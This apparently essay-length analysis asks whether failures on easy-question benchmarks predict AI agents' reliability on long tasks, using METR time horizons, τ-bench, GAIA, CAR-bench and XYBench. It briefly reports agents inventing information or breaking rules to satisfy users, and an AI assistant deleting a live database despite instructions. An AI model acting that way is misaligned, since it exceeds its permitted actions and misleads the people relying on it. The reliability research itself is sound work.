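The best model on Humanity's First Exam failed 2.2% of runs. If each step of a 20-step task failed at that rate, the task would fail more than a third of the time. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that a single basic mistake can derail a longer task. But they tested only single answers, and they leave to future work the testing of agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps.

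### Repeated steps and corrected errors

The calculation assumes that each step fails independently. Suppose instead that a model always fails on 2% of the kinds of step it meets and never fails on the rest. Then 67% of tasks with 20 different kinds of step still succeed, but 98% of tasks that repeat one kind of step 20 times succeed. Each task also has the same outcome every time the model repeats it, so a company could find the tasks that fail by testing them beforehand.

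The calculation also assumes that no one corrects mistakes. If an agent catches 90% of its errors and redoes those steps with its usual 98% accuracy, its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 67% to 95%. If it catches half of them, the chance is 81%. Checking helps less with consistent failures, because an agent that miscounts a bunch of keys will probably miscount them again. Agents that write software can catch mistakes more easily, since they can run the code and see whether it works.

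### Evidence from long software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software.

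That result is hard to reconcile with a 2% failure rate on every simple step. If a 27-hour task consists of 1,620 one-minute steps and no errors are corrected, a model needs a failure rate of about 0.04% per step to succeed half the time. At 2% per step, it would almost never succeed. Either agents correct most of their mistakes, or the steps in these tasks are much easier for them than the questions in Humanity's First Exam. Both are likely. The steps are probably easier because most failures on that test involve pictures and its makers chose questions that models had failed.

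The horizon is uncertain. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as times usually vary between people, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. But even with a horizon of 12 hours, the failure rate per step would have to be about 0.1%.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 suggest that random slips are not the main reason long tasks fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

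METR runs each task six times, and on about two thirds of these tasks, all six of GPT-5's runs had the same result. If failures came only from independent slips at a fixed rate per minute, this would happen on about 3% to 7% of the tasks. So the outcome depended mostly on the task rather than on luck during the run.

Short tasks don't fit the simple model of a constant failure rate per minute either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. At a constant rate, a system that succeeds on 98% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 74% of half-hour tasks. Difficulty does rise with length above 30 minutes. Compounding may contribute, but longer tasks may also need harder ideas.

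METR doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Tests of easy questions also use very short tasks, and errors in their answer keys can distort the results in the same way.

### Success rates in everyday research work

METR's software tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, and a program can mark the results. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when the work is marked as a whole.

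OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. Their success rate was therefore near 50% on tasks far shorter than METR's 27 hours, though the two sets of tasks are very different.

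The commentator Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For September, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours from METR's data, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap could come from his extrapolation, since the 26.7 hours is projected from a general index of model ability and is not a METR measurement.

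These figures show that models are less dependable in real work than on METR's tasks, but not that small slips are the cause. If agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and fail at a constant rate per minute, they should finish only about 4% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI reports 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. The two figures may come from different tasks and models, but a gap that large suggests that many outcomes depend on something other than length.

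Some failures at work also involve abilities that easy questions don't test. In METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How consistent are agents?

Researchers have measured consistency directly on tasks that resemble real jobs. The best-known test is τ-bench, the customer service test that introduced pass^k. The leading agents of 2024 were often inconsistent on τ-bench.

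Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether this has improved. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They scored consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well a model's stated confidence matched its results, then averaged the three.

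Over those two years, this overall score rose much less than accuracy did. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Calibration, which means, for example, being right about 80% of the time when claiming 80% confidence, improved noticeably. Models improved only a little at giving the same result every time, and on GAIA they did not improve at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

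The measure of consistency needs careful reading. If a model succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, Rabanser and colleagues score the task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that a model always passes or always fails scores 1 for consistency. A task it passes four times in five scores 0.36, and one it passes three times in five scores 0.04. If an old model always fails a task and a new model passes it 90% of the time, consistency falls from 1 to 0.64, but the chance of passing five times in a row rises from zero to 59%. Users are better off with the new model, so slow progress on this measure doesn't mean that they see as many failures as before.

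Models handled technical faults such as an unresponsive tool well, but many lost accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the instructions. Some of that loss may come from instructions whose meaning had changed, because GPT-4o had often altered the meaning of theorems when it reworded them for Thomas and Thomas.

Faulty tasks are a less likely explanation for the inconsistency. An earlier study found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy and calibration were higher on those 26 tasks than on all 50, but consistency did not reliably improve.

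Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a good enough model will be reliable. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger for easy questions. If a model is right on 97.8% of runs, its chance of four correct answers in a row to a typical question must be between 91% and 97.8%, so repeated runs add little information beyond accuracy.

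*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a test of voice assistants for cars, poses a difficulty closer to that of the car wash question. It gave agents 58 tools for jobs such as navigation and charging, and a simulated user who sometimes made ambiguous requests. When a request was ambiguous, the agent had to ask for clarification or look up the missing information before acting. Even leading reasoning models consistently succeeded on fewer than half of these tasks, because they acted too early. When a tool or a piece of information was missing, they often made something up or broke a rule to satisfy the user.

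The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and a language model played the user. Still, acting before checking what the request requires plausibly links these failures to failures on questions with a hidden constraint.

Other errors in these tests are harder to connect with easy questions. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which could result from either an arithmetic slip or a misread fare rule. Rabanser and colleagues also cite incidents from real use. In one, Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Most people would find that instruction easy to follow, but a test of counting or spelling would not have predicted the failure.

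How much these failures matter depends on whether someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

### Are the questions too unusual?

One criticism of easy-question tests is that people choose the questions because models fail them, so the scores don't describe everyday requests. A failure rate in use depends on what people ask as well as on how the model answers:

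failure rate in use = sum over kinds of task of (share of requests × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose a model fails 20% of the time when it counts overlapping objects and 0.1% of the time on everything else. Someone who asks for such a count once in 1,000 requests would see an overall failure rate of about 0.12%. A warehouse that uses the same model only to count overlapping stock in photographs would see it fail 20% of the time. The warehouse could learn about the problem from a filtered test, but neither user could learn their overall failure rate from it.

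A list of known failures is therefore more useful for showing where a model fails than for estimating how often it fails. Gans makes this point with his model of a bridge whose planks sag more the longer they are. Someone who can't see the pylons should stay off if the typical plank underfoot is too long to be safe, but someone who can see them can keep to the short spans. Gans also argues that users learn slowly from experience where a model is weak, so published failures could save them time. Models' own confidence is of limited help, since on GAIA it has become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

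Another criticism is that some questions test how a reader treats an odd request more than they test reasoning. For example, a person who asks whether to walk to a car wash might be joking. A model that assumes the stew was on the stove, as people apparently did in Studdiford and Lupyan's test, has interpreted the question differently from its author but may still understand how stoves work.

This criticism applies to some questions more than others. It barely applies to counting mugs in a picture. People usually took the altered riddles literally, so odd wording alone doesn't explain the models' mistakes on those. The criticism is also weaker for paired questions. If a model recommends carrying a couch home as readily as a lamp, the strangeness of the question is a poor explanation, because both questions are equally strange.

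### Misguided questions from real users

People also ask assistants misguided questions in earnest. *XYBench*, from the research institute Ai2, collects 8,115 questions in which someone asks for help with an approach that won't achieve their goal. For example, a user asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the problem is that the cupcakes are too warm. The answer depends on a hidden fact, like the location of the car in the car wash question, but a person might easily make this request.

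On questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, five models included a solution to the underlying problem in 59% to 71% of their answers. GPT-5 had the highest rate, slightly above the 67% for the top human answers. But only 41% of GPT-5's answers, and 35% to 41% of the other models', focused mainly on the underlying problem, compared with 55% of the human answers. Like the models that identified an impossible task and carried on with it, these models often mentioned the right solution but spent most of the answer on the wrong one.

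A language model generated 6,272 of the questions (77%) from WikiHow guides, although Ai2 describes the questions as real-world ones. Only 1,741 came from public forums. The forum results are therefore better evidence about real requests, though many forum questions need programming knowledge and are not easy for people.

The comparison with people also has limits. Ai2 used the top human answers to work out what each person really wanted, which gives those answers an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the emphasis of each answer and agreed with human reviewers only 74% to 80% of the time. The set leaves out questions where a direct answer is enough, so an assistant that told every user to try something else would do well.

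XYBench shows that a weakness similar to the one in the car wash question also appears when models answer people's real requests. It can't show how consistent the answers are, because each model answered each question only once.

### What evidence would establish a link?

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A score on Humanity's First Exam supports a claim about how often a model fails those questions. It doesn't support a claim about elementary tasks in general, because adversarial filtering keeps the questions from being a fair sample of such tasks. A claim about reliability at work needs further evidence that models with better scores also make fewer mistakes there.

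Neither Kelly and colleagues nor Rabanser and colleagues tested whether failures on easy questions predict failures in real use. Kelly and colleagues say that the unevenness they found extends to agents and office work, but the other studies they cite as support did not give the same models easy questions and compare the results.

A direct test would compare models' scores on easy questions with their error rates on logged work that people had checked. It would also have to account for general ability, since newer models tend to do better on almost everything. Models sometimes rank differently on easy and hard questions. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored four points higher than GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond, the refined set of expert questions, but 20 points lower on family pass^4. Scores on easy questions would give users new information if they predicted errors at work better than scores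 on hard questions did.

Even then, comparing models would give an imprecise answer. With 18 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.78, and models from the same company are not fully independent. Comparing kinds of task within each model would provide more data. If a model often misreads positions in test pictures but rarely makes mistakes with text, researchers could check whether its errors on expense claims also come mainly from photographed receipts.
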